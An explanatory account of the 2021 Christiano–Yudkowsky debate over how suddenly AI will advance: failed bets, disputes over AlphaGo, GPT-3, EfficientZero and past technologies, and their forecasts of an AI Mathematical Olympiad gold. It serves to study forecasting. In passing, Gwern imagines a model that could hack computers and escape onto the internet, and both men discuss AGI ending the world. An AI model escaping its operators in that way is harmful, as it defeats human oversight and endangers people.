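This troubled Christiano more because Yudkowsky also said that events were proving him right. Christiano first stated his rule when he predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would lose ground to other AI companies. He told Yudkowsky he was welcome to predict the opposite, "but no saying in retrospect that reality proved you right if you don't". Just before midnight he generalized the rule. He could accept that their real disagreement would make no observable difference before the end, but in that case Yudkowsky should not claim credit for his worldview's great predictions or say that the rival worldview had made bad ones.

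The rule binds Christiano as well, who could not claim a few quiet years as a victory if Yudkowsky had expected them too.

Yudkowsky added the qualification that if Christiano correctly forecast the relative movement of share prices, readers should be impressed even though Yudkowsky had never contradicted him. This is true because share prices already reflect other traders' rival forecasts. Most questions about AI have no such market, so someone has to provide a rival forecast.

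### Signs that come too late

Around midnight, Christiano said he had mainly learned from the conversation that regulation and general sluggishness kept Yudkowsky from really expecting anyone to come out of nowhere with a model that earns a lot of money, even if they could do so with one that ends the world. This removed most of the easy tests, since money had been Christiano's only general way of judging whether an advance was a big deal.

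Yudkowsky gave further reasons for expecting no warning. The system that ends the world might be the first to reach the core of generality, or the first in which each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement. Christiano called these models "bonkers" and said he would love to bet on them, but he could not see that they led to many different predictions in advance. He asked whether Yudkowsky would be surprised if, ten years on, AI was a pretty big deal and there was still no AGI. Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised, since people might have built many useful things in areas where an AI can practise against itself or learn from huge collections of data. A decade like the one Christiano expected would therefore have been only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view.

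Christiano then proposed a bet on whether there would be a year of very fast economic growth before the end of the world, but immediately saw the problem for Yudkowsky: "you don't get to win until doom". Christiano could collect as soon as the growth came, but if the world ended without it, nobody would be left to pay Yudkowsky. A deadline would let Yudkowsky collect, but he would also win if AI merely arrived late, even if he had been wrong about everything they disagreed on. Christiano said they should formalise the bet at some point, but also needed a way for Yudkowsky to get credit.

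Yudkowsky asked whether they could observe anything before the end of the world that Christiano would see as Yudkowsky's view coming true. Christiano suggested that AI research might run into obstacles on the way to human level, or that an area people care about might see a sudden jump. He doubted that discovering the core of generality could serve as such a sign, since Yudkowsky seemed to think it would end the world immediately. Yudkowsky said this depended on what "immediately" meant, and that in some sad scenarios there would be "some tiny utility" in Christiano declaring him right six months before the end. Christiano said he cared a lot about those six months, but thought everything would probably be clearer by then with or without a bet. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about other people's ability to notice.

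Christiano suggested a possible early sign in scaling curves, which show how a model's errors fall as its developers make it larger. He asked whether these curves would look distinctive near the core of generality. Yudkowsky asked in return whether the curves jump when researchers switch to transformers, the network design behind the GPT models. Christiano thought not, though he had only one good graph in mind and said that his answer was partly a prediction. Yudkowsky then said that the technology that ends the world might begin with no big jump on existing tasks, but do well on tasks that few people work on and improve much faster there as it grew. A smooth curve on familiar tasks would therefore have been little evidence of who was right, and Yudkowsky did not predict a jagged one.

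Christiano and Yudkowsky talked for two hours without agreeing on a bet. Christiano stopped at 12:13 a.m. because he needed to sleep. He wrote that they should try to figure something out, but that it would be good not to finalise a bet until Yudkowsky had some way to come out ahead.

### Christiano's offer in the comments

MIRI published the log, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), that November, and the two men continued the argument in the comments. Christiano made a standing offer to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic Yudkowsky chose related to AI, science or technology. He said he would take Yudkowsky's views more seriously if Yudkowsky's forecasts were about as good as his own where they disagreed.

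Christiano listed areas where he expected to predict better than Yudkowsky, including test scores for AI systems one, two and five years ahead, the economic impact of particular uses, total investment in AI, the training cost of prominent models, and progress in other fields such as solar power and fusion. To separate smooth progress from jumpy progress, he suggested taking ten measured quantities and asking how many would have a year with four times more change than any earlier year. Karnofsky had given him this idea. It provides a way to quantify "jumpier", at least for measures with a known history, without requiring agreement about AGI. Christiano preferred that both state their numbers in public, let informed readers point out facts they had missed, and then revise, so that a bet would test their general outlooks rather than their knowledge of particular details.

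Christiano thought the negotiations were failing because Yudkowsky gave no probabilities to compare, not because the two had compared probabilities and found them the same. If Yudkowsky could not name anything short of AGI that he expected to predict better, Christiano thought that people should mostly ignore the "bluster" and that Yudkowsky should probably stop it.

Yudkowsky saw two basic problems with finding a bet. The first was that their stories begin the same way, with both men extending straight lines. His looked like "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and Christiano's looked like smooth growth that eventually ends the world smoothly. The second was that the stories were about different things. Yudkowsky cared much less than Christiano about how much money people invest in Intel, for example, and had not tried to become an expert on it.

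The explanation about straight lines may well be true of many questions, but it is hard to reconcile with other things Yudkowsky wrote in the same thread. He said that where Christiano expects a trend to continue, he would shrug and say it might continue or might break. Someone who says this gives a break a higher probability than Christiano does, so the two forecasts differ and a bet is possible. Christiano pressed him on this, arguing that if Yudkowsky believed some smooth measure always exists but nobody can tell beforehand which one, then Christiano should be more confident than Yudkowsky that any particular line would stay smooth. Christiano asked why he could not just start naming lines.

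Christiano suspected that he and Yudkowsky might disagree about ordinary things because Yudkowsky spent too much time reading papers and press releases, which give a misleading picture, and was not that familiar with what was happening on the ground. He expected them to differ somewhat on almost any quantity they picked. He named several habits that he thought would make Yudkowsky less accurate, such as overestimating how often measurable trends break and how far DeepMind was ahead of other laboratories.

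### Forecasting without an opponent

Yudkowsky did not see why Christiano needed him. If Christiano knew the facts better, he could write up "Paul's View of the Next Five Years". Yudkowsky might then find something in it to bet against, and if not, Christiano would still earn credit for being right. Yudkowsky thought he could do the same in macroeconomics by saying things that seemed obvious to him but would surprise many of his readers. He had tried to write such a book but had only unfinished drafts. He was also trying to write up his own view of the next five years, assuming that the world would start to end in 2025, which his model did not rule out. But he had lately been too tired to write long pieces.

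He named two people who had earned credit in this way. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had predicted that deep learning would work at all and later that he could conquer Go. Dario Amodei had predicted that simply making networks bigger would produce GPT-2 and GPT-3. He said that Amodei "clearly called it in advance", and that it was not enough for Christiano to say afterwards that GPT-3 had not surprised him. A commenter named Jotto999 objected that such predictions do not make a meaningful record, because nobody had precisely defined the events or assigned them probabilities beforehand.

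Christiano replied that most of his predictions felt boring to him. He asked what he was supposed to do under Yudkowsky's rules if Yudkowsky thought crazy events were common and he thought they were rare. He proposed collecting five events to which Yudkowsky gave a 20% chance and Christiano gave 5%. If none happened, Christiano would get a point.

The arithmetic supports him, if the events are independent. Each time an event fails to happen, the likelihood ratio is 95/80 in Christiano's favour. If none of the five happens, the ratio is (95/80)⁵, or about 2.4 to one, which is a little over one bit of evidence. If exactly one happens, the ratio is (20/5) × (80/95)⁴, or about two to one in Yudkowsky's favour. A neutral reader could therefore learn something from five modest disagreements, whoever turns out to be right. Yudkowsky could also have come out ahead without giving any of the events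 even a 50% chance, so such a bet would not have required him to know what was going to happen.

Christiano contrasted this with a forecast that he published alone. He asked how listing twenty surprising events, two of which then happened, would help him decide whether to pay more attention to Yudkowsky. If he had given each event 5%, he would have expected one to happen, so two would be unremarkable. Nobody could tell whose view the result favoured without Yudkowsky's probabilities for the same events. If Yudkowsky had given each event 10%, the result would favour him by about 1.5 to one, but if he had given each 20%, it would favour Christiano by about 1.4 to one.

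A lone forecast still has some uses. It can show whether a forecaster's 5% events happen about 5% of the time, and it keeps him from later remembering his expectations as more accurate than they were. Yudkowsky was right that Christiano could have written one. But Christiano was claiming that his forecasts were better than Yudkowsky's, not that they met any absolute standard.

When the pseudonymous writer Gwern criticised the use of smooth graphs in the same thread, Yudkowsky explained more fully why he had trouble betting. Researchers can plot how well a language model predicts text against the computing power they use on it, and the line may well be smooth. Yudkowsky did not much care about that line unless somebody could say which abilities would appear where along it. He compared this to wanting to know when humans will land on the Moon and being given a smooth graph of brain size over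 the last million years. The milestones he cared about were hard to define even after the fact, and far harder to choose in advance.

Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was happy to use gradualist measures to forecast the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or its performance on existing tests. Yudkowsky could propose other measures if he thought these were wrong, but Christiano was sceptical if he could not. Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky could not effectively predict anything quantitative, though he accepted that Yudkowsky was honest in saying he did not understand how gradualists make their predictions. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, thought Yudkowsky had just made a falsifiable claim about sudden changes, and told him to name one, define it and propose the bet. Yudkowsky pointed to a parallel discussion of mathematical theorem-proving, which made him "slightly hopeful"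 and which produced the forecast on the Mathematical Olympiad.

Yudkowsky tentatively guessed that AGI would kill everyone before companies sold self-driving cars. A reader offered to bet that at least a month would pass between the first fully self-driving car on the road and the end of the world. Yudkowsky did not take the bet. He could predict very little from his model about how much time would remain once people could buy such a car, so he would learn from its arrival only how hard the technical and regulatory problems had been.

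### How readers judged the exchange

After these failures, Christiano said that his view of AGI rested on beliefs that also bear on near-term questions, and that he expected to forecast those questions better because his beliefs were more accurate. If Yudkowsky's view of AGI had no connection with any near-term question on which they disagreed, Christiano considered this an important asymmetry between them. But he partly withdrew his complaint, saying that he did not know whether betting was a good use of anyone's time and that perhaps they should agree to disagree. In that case, he wrote, it had been particularly bad of him to claim the epistemic high ground. He had found Yudkowsky's reading of his essay condescending and had wanted a nice way to show that Yudkowsky was wrong.

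Another reader ran a survey in the comments, asking people to place themselves on a scale from 1, for Christiano, to 9, for Yudkowsky, before and after reading the log. Across 35 answers, the average moved towards Yudkowsky, from 5.2 to 6.06, and the median rose from 5 to 7. The sample was small and included only people who were willing to read a long transcript and answer a survey about it. One commenter was not surprised by the direction, because Yudkowsky had made lots of arguments and Christiano almost none. Christiano had spent the chat describing what each of them believed, in order to find a bet, and had said little about his reasons. This may have lost him support among these readers, but the survey did not measure who would have forecast better. One respondent had not changed position because the log was so confusing that they could not clearly state what the two men disagreed about.

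Some readers held the lack of bets against Yudkowsky. One wrote that he "seemed like" he was avoiding bets and making his theory unfalsifiable, and that a confidently correct person would not do this. This reader had expected as much, so their opinion barely changed, and they later worried that they had put the criticism too strongly. A commenter called DPiepgrass agreed with Christiano that Yudkowsky's model probably had a limited ability to predict the near term. DPiepgrass did not conclude that the model was wrong, but was puzzled that Yudkowsky had not explained himself more clearly.

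## Arguing over past breakthroughs

Christiano and Yudkowsky could not agree on a bet about the future, so they argued about past AI progress. Evidence that AI had already progressed in jumps would give some support to Yudkowsky's view, while evidence that it had followed its earlier trends would give some to Christiano's. But everyone knew how the events had turned out, and hardly anyone had written down a forecast beforehand. The main disputes were about the AI systems AlphaGo, GPT-3 and EfficientZero.

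### Go and chess

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo contained very little new technology yet broke the trend in Go-playing strength. He concluded that a system with 95% of the technology could have far less than 95% of the effect.

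Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, the log of a conversation on 20 and 21 September 2021, he asked Yudkowsky how he pictured a graph of chess programs' strength over time, and whether neural networks caused a noticeable jump. Yudkowsky expected a small jump for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, then a levelling off, then another jump for DeepMind's programs. But Yudkowsky had no strong opinion, and he could not remember anyone saying that chess progress had risen above its trend.

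Christiano attributed the fast progress in Go to earlier neglect. People had invested extremely little in improving Go programs before DeepMind, he argued, so a large laboratory could make a lot of progress quickly. If he is right, AlphaGo supports an abrupt takeoff only if people will also neglect the research that leads to AGI. Christiano told Yudkowsky that his argument now depended on this assumption.

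The next morning Christiano posted figures. His list of chess ratings probably ended too early to show the full effect of neural networks, so he didn't know the answer to his own question. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year between 1980 and 2015. (A stone is a unit of handicap, one extra piece that a weaker player may place on the board before the game.) By 2012 they had reached a strong amateur level. The AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui came about four years later and was four or five stones stronger by DeepMind's estimate, so it was close to the trend. The best humans were only another stone or two ahead. AlphaGo Zero broke from the trend more sharply in 2017, gaining about eight more stones.

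Yudkowsky was suspicious of Christiano's use of "stones" to measure progress in Go, because someone might have searched past data for a unit that made progress look predictable. He thought the obvious choice was the Elo rating. Christiano replied that his "stone" was just a name for 230 Elo points, and that his Go graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

Measured in Elo, though, the jump looked bigger than Christiano had first said. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at that rate in five years. Christiano subtracted at least two years for more powerful hardware, and allowed for games between versions of one program exaggerating rating differences. His estimate had started the morning at about five years ahead of trend and ended at about ten, which he agreed was "just a lot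 bigger than 5". By AI Impacts' definition, this is a discontinuity of about ten years. Yudkowsky was closer to right about the size of the jump, but the figures don't show whether Christiano was wrong about its cause.

Yudkowsky did not recall the AI field announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that AI would soon challenge the top Go players. Christiano thought that an earlier paper on neural networks for Go had made the result quite easy to foresee. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano had said so on record at the time. Yudkowsky said such a prediction would be "the actually impressive feat" and would persuade him that AI was more regular than he had found it. Christiano could only offer to search his old comments on the forum LessWrong.

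Other people had left written forecasts about Go. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that Go programs were improving by about one amateur grade a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee less than two years later, so the forecast from the trend had failed badly. Yudkowsky remembered superforecasters giving AlphaGo only a 20% chance against Lee, but a reader checked and found that two forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, had given it about 65% just before the match. Those forecasters already knew that Fan Hui had lost, so their success is only weak evidence of whether anyone could have predicted AlphaGo in 2014.

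A good test in 2014 would have been to predict the Elo rating of the best Go program at the end of 2017. Suppose a believer in trends had given a 5% chance that the rating would be more than five years ahead of the trend, and a believer in jumps had given 20%. AlphaGo would then have favoured the believer in jumps by four to one. But Christiano's explanation depends on spending, so each would also have needed to say what they expected if a company like DeepMind started working on Go. If both had said 20% in that case, AlphaGo would not be evidence for either view.

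### GPT-3 and the text-prediction score

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. The main argument about it took place in the comments under the first Christiano–Yudkowsky log. Matthew Barnett posted a graph of how language models' scores on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, had changed over the years. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend by only one or two years of ordinary progress.

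The score on the graph was perplexity. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *N* words that actually come next in a text, its perplexity is 1 divided by the *N*th root of *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ. For example, if a text has two words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/10 and 1/40, the product is 1/400, its square root is 1/20, and the perplexity is 20. The model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words. GPT-2 scored 35.8 on the Penn Treebank and GPT-3 scored 20.5.

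Gwern Branwen replied that GPT-3's impact "had nothing whatsoever to do with" this number. He said people were impressed because GPT-3 could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples, and he knew of nobody who had forecast in 2018 that this ability would appear at a particular size or score. He argued that a forecaster asked at what score a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, or when it would pass a well-known reasoning test, could answer only by extending the line. Gwern also argued that a long smooth curve is a stack of S-shaped ones, each from a new technique that eventually runs out, and that the curve stops if nobody finds the next technique. The older search methods in Go had run out, and programs that used only those methods still could not match human champions in 2021.

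Skill at arithmetic can jump from one model to the next even when prediction error falls smoothly. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reports that the second-largest version, with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), got fewer than one in ten three-digit additions right. The largest, with 175 billion, got about 80% right, although its prediction error was on the same smooth curve as the smaller models'. One commenter pointed out that the skill might well improve gradually at the sizes in between. But developers increase size in big steps, so a single step can produce half the improvement without warning.

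Another commenter used Go to describe a straight line that *would* be useful. Someone plots the Elo ratings of Go programs over time and adds a horizontal line at the level of human professionals. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their games. If a program gains 200 points a year, it takes four years to go from 400 points behind the professionals, winning 9% of games, to 400 points ahead, winning 91%. Forecasters can predict this fairly sudden change because they know where to put the horizontal line, but nobody knew where to put it for most of the skills that Gwern asked about.

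Barnett said he had meant only that the score was predictable. He could not name anyone who had forecast GPT-3's abilities, but he thought this would damage Christiano's theory only if its supporters had forecast that the abilities would *not* appear. He also found it a little suspicious that the things that jumped were harder to measure than the things that improved smoothly. This is a fair warning about impressions such as "shocking", but the arithmetic scores jumped even though they are easy to measure.

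Christiano thought the spikes in ability that Gwern described were mostly measurement artefacts. He thought the interesting claim in GPT-3 was that scaling trends would continue when pessimists had expected them to break. Yudkowsky partly agreed. When Ngo asked on 4 October whether GPT-3 was evidence for Christiano's view, Yudkowsky answered that it was some evidence for Dario Amodei's viewpoint, which seemed close to Christiano's (Ngo and Yudkowsky).

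The same problem had come up over a much older forecast, even though that one was written down. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need ten trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030, but he did not say clearly enough which date was his forecast for human-level AI. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had been right about how computing power would grow and wrong about everything he derived from it, since human-level AI did not arrive around 2010. Christiano and Cotra read him as predicting human-level AI for around 2030, when the power would be cheap. Christiano pointed out that this reading would make Moravec one of the most accurate forecasters of his time, even in Yudkowsky's judgment.

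Yudkowsky did suggest one observation about language models that would support his view before the end of the world. Cotra had asked how far his view of AI depends on humans surpassing chimpanzees through better brain design rather than bigger brains. Christiano guessed that size was the main difference, but Yudkowsky objected that elephants' brains are three to four times as heavy as ours. He said that if GPT-style systems stopped improving with size and needed a new architecture, this would favour his view of how humans differ from chimpanzees. Christiano thought that asking for *any* innovation was "a kind of silly bar", because OpenAI had already made small changes between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yudkowsky replied that he would count the transformer but not those changes. He would not say what else he would count, because he did not want anyone to find the innovation. Giving a sealed list to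 a referee might have solved this problem, but they did not discuss it.

### Whether scale predicts particular abilities

Researchers have since tested Gwern's complaint. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of abilities on which small language models scored near chance and large ones scored well above it. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models.

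Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests, much as Christiano had said. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability *q*. If only a perfect answer counts, the model scores *q*⁵. As *q* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer's group gave credit for partly correct answers, most of the sharp jumps they examined became smooth curves. This is a stronger reply to Wei's claim that the jumps are unpredictable than to Gwern. For a user who needs the correct sum, the ability still appears late and suddenly, and a forecaster still has to know in advance to track *q*.

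OpenAI provided the best example of such a forecast in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Before training finished, its researchers recorded predictions of how often GPT-4 would solve sets of programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The predictions were mostly accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest set. OpenAI also reported that some abilities remained hard to predict, and described a task on which larger models had performed worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues re-examined published data on how performance on specific tasks changes with scale, and found a predictable pattern in only 39% of cases.

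So forecasters can sometimes predict a named skill from scale, if they have a good test for it and results from a series of smaller models. This helps the case of Christiano, who had offered to forecast benchmarks. It helps less with the questions Gwern cared about most, because there is no long series of measured results for a skill such as escaping onto the internet.

Even people who expected the error to keep falling could disagree about what would follow. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, a LessWrong post, sets out the enthusiasts' argument that continued scaling leads to AGI, but predicts that bigger models will not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 is not. It expects them to produce text that sounds more like abstract reasoning, but says that "little will come of it". The forecast about reasoning now looks wrong, though developers have relied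 on new training methods as well as on size.

To settle the GPT-3 dispute, someone in early 2020 could have listed tasks, such as three-digit addition, and asked each side how well a model a hundred times the size of GPT-2 would do on them. A gradualist who had put 80% on the right range for addition would have shown that the smooth line in Barnett's graph helps predict skills. The graph alone shows only that the line was fairly smooth.

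### EfficientZero

On 19 October 2021, Yudkowsky had conceded that a graph of record results in AI was slight evidence for Christiano's view. Two weeks later he thought he had found much stronger evidence against it. EfficientZero, a new program, learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. MuZero, DeepMind's earlier program, had reached higher scores but needed 20 billion frames, or 200 million in a more efficient version that replayed past frames. On 3 November, in Christiano and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky wrote that this result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". He considered this line of research the closest to AGI, and DeepMind had put substantial effort into it.

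They first had to work out how big the improvement was. Rohin Shah noticed that the paper claimed scores 170% and 180% better than the previous best, or 2.7 and 2.8 times as high. Yudkowsky thought a ratio of game scores meant little. He had emailed one of the paper's authors to ask how many frames the previous best program would need to catch up. Shah agreed this was a reasonable measure, but warned that the comparison would be noisy because Atari programs often stop improving however long they train. Gwern guessed that the more efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as many frames.

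Christiano could believe Gwern's factor of four but thought the real factor was probably higher, and said a higher one would make the result "at least possibly surprising". He agreed that frames were the right unit. He roughly estimated that programs had become four times as efficient one year and twice as efficient the next, so he did not find another factor of four mind-blowing.

Christiano also doubted that EfficientZero had beaten a serious effort by DeepMind. Even when MuZero came out, it was not the best program at learning from so few frames. A small academic group held the record in late 2020 with a program that was better than MuZero at predicting what the game would do next, though MuZero was better at searching through possible moves. EfficientZero combined these strengths. If DeepMind had put at least as much work into this problem after MuZero and made little progress, Christiano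 would have given a similar project only a 10–20% chance of a big improvement. Without that effort by DeepMind, he found the result much less surprising.

Beth Barnes thought the key idea was obvious and said people had been discussing it since about 2018. Ngo asked why DeepMind had worked so much on Atari if it was not interesting. Christiano answered that learning the games absurdly fast was only one of many Atari problems, and not among the more interesting ones.

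Yudkowsky used this defence against Christiano. If Christiano's view allowed a big jump because nobody had worked hard on the problem for two years, then the research that finally leads to AGI might be neglected in the same way. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this not happening. He expected anything close to transformative AI to have far more people and money behind it than language models had in 2021, and he put the investment in EfficientZero's problem at least a thousand times below that. He said he would have been really surprised if the Atari paper had turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making robots learn, a problem that much larger and better-funded teams were already working on.

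Yudkowsky then asked for consistency, arguing that most of the records in his October graph were not highly profitable either, so if EfficientZero was no evidence against Christiano, the graph should not be much evidence for him. Christiano did not really answer this. He said most things people work hard on improve gradually, and that he would prefer to make predictions in advance.

Christiano had already explained why one surprise could not decide the matter. Suppose that a year earlier he had given a 10% chance that the number of frames needed would fall by more than a factor of four, and that Yudkowsky had given 25%. A bigger fall would favour Yudkowsky by 2.5 to one. But each similar benchmark without such a large improvement would favour Christiano by 90/75, or 1.2 to one, and five of those would cancel the surprise. Yudkowsky had noticed EfficientZero because it was striking, and nobody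 was counting the benchmarks on which little had happened. To settle the dispute, they would have had to choose the benchmarks before the results came in.

### Aeroplanes, bombs and other technologies

Both men also thought the history of technology supported their view. In September, Christiano had said that he expected AI to develop like early computers, aeroplanes, trains, solar panels "or basically anything else", and that Yudkowsky expected it to be like nuclear weapons. He asked for another example of a technology with such a sudden impact, and Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. Christiano replied that people had to make it much better before it mattered, and that by then aircraft were becoming an industry. In his view, inventions usually start small, then attract large investments and improve steadily as they become important.

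Yudkowsky suggested that with enough ingenuity one could make even the atomic bomb look like gradual progress, by plotting destruction per unit of the whole industry's spending instead of destruction per bomb. Christiano agreed that the bomb was a more extreme case than almost anything else, but said it was not nearly as extreme as what Yudkowsky expected of AI. The bomb had taken years and tens of billions of dollars to build, and the country that built it accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

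Yudkowsky said he expected AGI to differ from all of these past breakthroughs. Christiano agreed that this was Yudkowsky's view, but still saw no short-term prediction in it.

Yudkowsky also doubted that foresighted investors make change gradual. That week, markets were falling over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company he had been reading about for weeks. He asked why investment in AI should arrive early enough to smooth its effects if traders react so late even in heavily traded markets. Christiano noted that the market had fallen 1.5% from Friday to Tuesday, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks, and left readers to draw their own conclusions. Yudkowsky said he meant the wilder swings in assets more closely tied to Evergrande. Neither had said beforehand what size of fall would count as evidence.

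More people took part in *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, which began two days later. Rob Bensinger argued that physics does not depend on what humans find impressive. He said that someone who wanted to predict the effect of the first atomic bomb should have studied chain reactions, not the first telescopes and steam engines. Shah replied that nuclear weapons used entirely new physics, which gave people reason, even before the first test, to expect a jump. He saw no comparable reason to expect one in AI.

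AI Impacts searched 38 historical trends for jumps and found ten events that caused large ones. It had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its results do not show how common jumps are. Several of the jumps were on measures that mattered little. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, sent a shell several times higher than anything people had launched before, but it achieved little as a weapon. Other jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold, as in 1919, when the first aeroplane able to cross the Atlantic nonstop made the trip far faster than any ship. In a comment, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate how often technologies jump and arrived at 24%. Shah thought the right starting figure for AI was lower, perhaps even 5%.

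Past technologies could still have provided a fair test, as long as neither side knew the answers. The two sides could have drawn 20 technologies at random, each stated how many they expected to contain a jump of ten years or more, and then looked up the data. Suppose one forecaster expected jumps in 25% of technologies and another in 5%. Four jumps among the 20 would have favoured the first forecaster by about 14 to one, while a single jump would have favoured the second by about 18 to one.

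On 4 November, Yudkowsky said that he and Christiano should perhaps have more disagreements about the past, because it is concrete and they could often check it in more detail than either already knew. Christiano was willing. He worried more about letting Yudkowsky pick arbitrary things to predict, because knowledge of the subject would then matter too much. They next discussed the evolution of human intelligence, whose outcome both already knew.

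## The Mathematical Olympiad forecast and how it came out

In November 2021, in the comments under their first log, Yudkowsky and Christiano finally gave different probabilities for the same event, an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano ended up at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. Two companies announced gold-level results in July 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better.

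IMO contestants attempt three problems on each of two consecutive days, with four and a half hours per day. They write proofs, and experts mark each one out of seven, for a maximum of 42 points. According to Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks AI progress, about 8% of contestants get gold. Full marks on four problems were enough for gold in three of the ten contests before 2025, and the other seven contests required five. The last problem of each day, number 3 or 6, is usually the hardest, and some of these are difficult even for professional mathematicians.

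### How the two numbers arose

Christiano had suggested in the comments that theorem-proving might be an important early indicator, because researchers could use it to judge large models without spending billions of dollars on training infrastructure. Yudkowsky guessed that he was more optimistic about theorem-proving than Christiano was. He expected it to produce amazing demonstrations but not to make money, and he asked whether there was anything Christiano thought it should *not* be able to do within five years.

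In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano replied that he would extend roughly straight lines through results such as those for GPT-f, an OpenAI language model trained to write proofs a computer can check. He thought the IMO grand challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, was "significantly more than 5 years away". His median guess, which he said he had hardly thought about, was that in five years programs would solve 10% of the problems on the IMO's shortlist, excluding geometry and three-variable inequalities, which he considered easy for machines.

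Yudkowsky suspected the field lacked one key idea, as Go had before neural networks were combined with tree search. He "would not be surprised at all" by shocking headlines about theorem-proving in 2023 and an IMO gold in 2024. He asked whether Christiano would count this against Christiano's own view, since he could imagine Christiano explaining afterwards that nobody had spent much money on the problem before. Christiano said a win in 2024 would surprise him at about the 1% level. He had no trend he could extend that far, so the question tested other parts of his model. He also wanted a probability from Yudkowsky, and suggested they discuss a more likely event if it was only 2%.

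Another commenter then reported that forecasters on Metaculus gave an AI about an 8% chance of meeting the challenge by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky put his own probability at 16% or more. He later said he had seen the Metaculus figure, found it absurd and doubled it, and would have to look into things before he could say how much higher to go. Christiano's 1% had made him nervous and had probably influenced him a little, but he thought the two of them should compare their first estimates.

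Christiano changed his forecast much more. He went from 1% for 2024 to less than 4% for the end of 2025, and then, at Cotra's suggestion, specified that he meant gold, not bronze. He then went through the ten Olympiad papers from 2011 to 2020, asking whether a very impressive theorem-proving program could have won gold on each. He thought it unlikely in four years, tough but possible in another four, and imaginable in the remaining two. He had underestimated how often a contestant could win gold by solving only four problems, and a program that kept entering would eventually get one of the easier years. He felt he deserved to lose some points for his 4% whatever happened, and he raised his forecast to 8%.

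Barnett wanted an event to which Yudkowsky gave well over 50%, so that a win would look more like a success for his model. Yudkowsky answered that it would be very hard to find anything in the next five years that he put at 75% and Christiano at 25%. Bensinger suggested that Yudkowsky has a flatter distribution. On this reading, Yudkowsky thinks huge progress is possible in theorem-proving or some other area, but doesn't expect it in any particular one. The 16% therefore came from his general uncertainty and a hunch about a missing idea, not from the core of generality or any other specific part of his theory.

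Yudkowsky also asked how much warning Christiano expected to have. He complained that sceptics who say something won't happen within five or ten years are often right for a while, but keep saying it until two years before it happens. He had once asked a gathering of prominent AI researchers for the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. Only one answered, naming Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. AI reached the stated level the year after that two-year period ended. Christiano replied that he would become less confident as AI got closer to an IMO gold. He had no fixed horizon, but in theorem-proving he could not predict far ahead, because people had invested so little in it that they could quickly spend far more.

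### The terms and the scoring

In February 2022, OpenAI announced a theorem-proving program that had solved many problems from American school contests and two from past IMOs. Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, took the occasion to restate the forecasts and give each man a last chance to change them. The terms were as follows:

- An AI that somebody built before the contest had to be able to win gold at the IMO in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the time limits and other conditions of the grand challenge. Christiano gave this less than 8%, and Yudkowsky more than 16%.
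- Christiano separately gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem of any of those contests. This usually meant problem 6. It meant problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

Neither man staked any money. Christiano added the second forecast because he was more confident that machines would fail to solve the hardest problems, especially odd ones that fit no standard method. Among people, solving those problems is correlated with winning gold, but a machine might win gold by solving all the routine problems in an easy year. He would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing each year's exam, but thought it better to commit to a rule.

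Readers soon found weaknesses in the rule. One pointed out that problem 3 in 2005 has a one-line proof for a computer with the right tool. Christiano agreed, and estimated that there might easily be a 10% chance that an inequality like this would be the hardest problem in one of the four years. If a serious effort had a 50% chance of solving it, that route alone would give 5%, more than the 4% he had stated for all routes together, but he did not change his number. A former IMO silver medallist, who had served on the jury of an even harder contest, thought the gap between the two forecasts was too small. He went through the 2015 paper and concluded that a specialised program might solve the first five problems, for 35 points, without coming close to solving the sixth.

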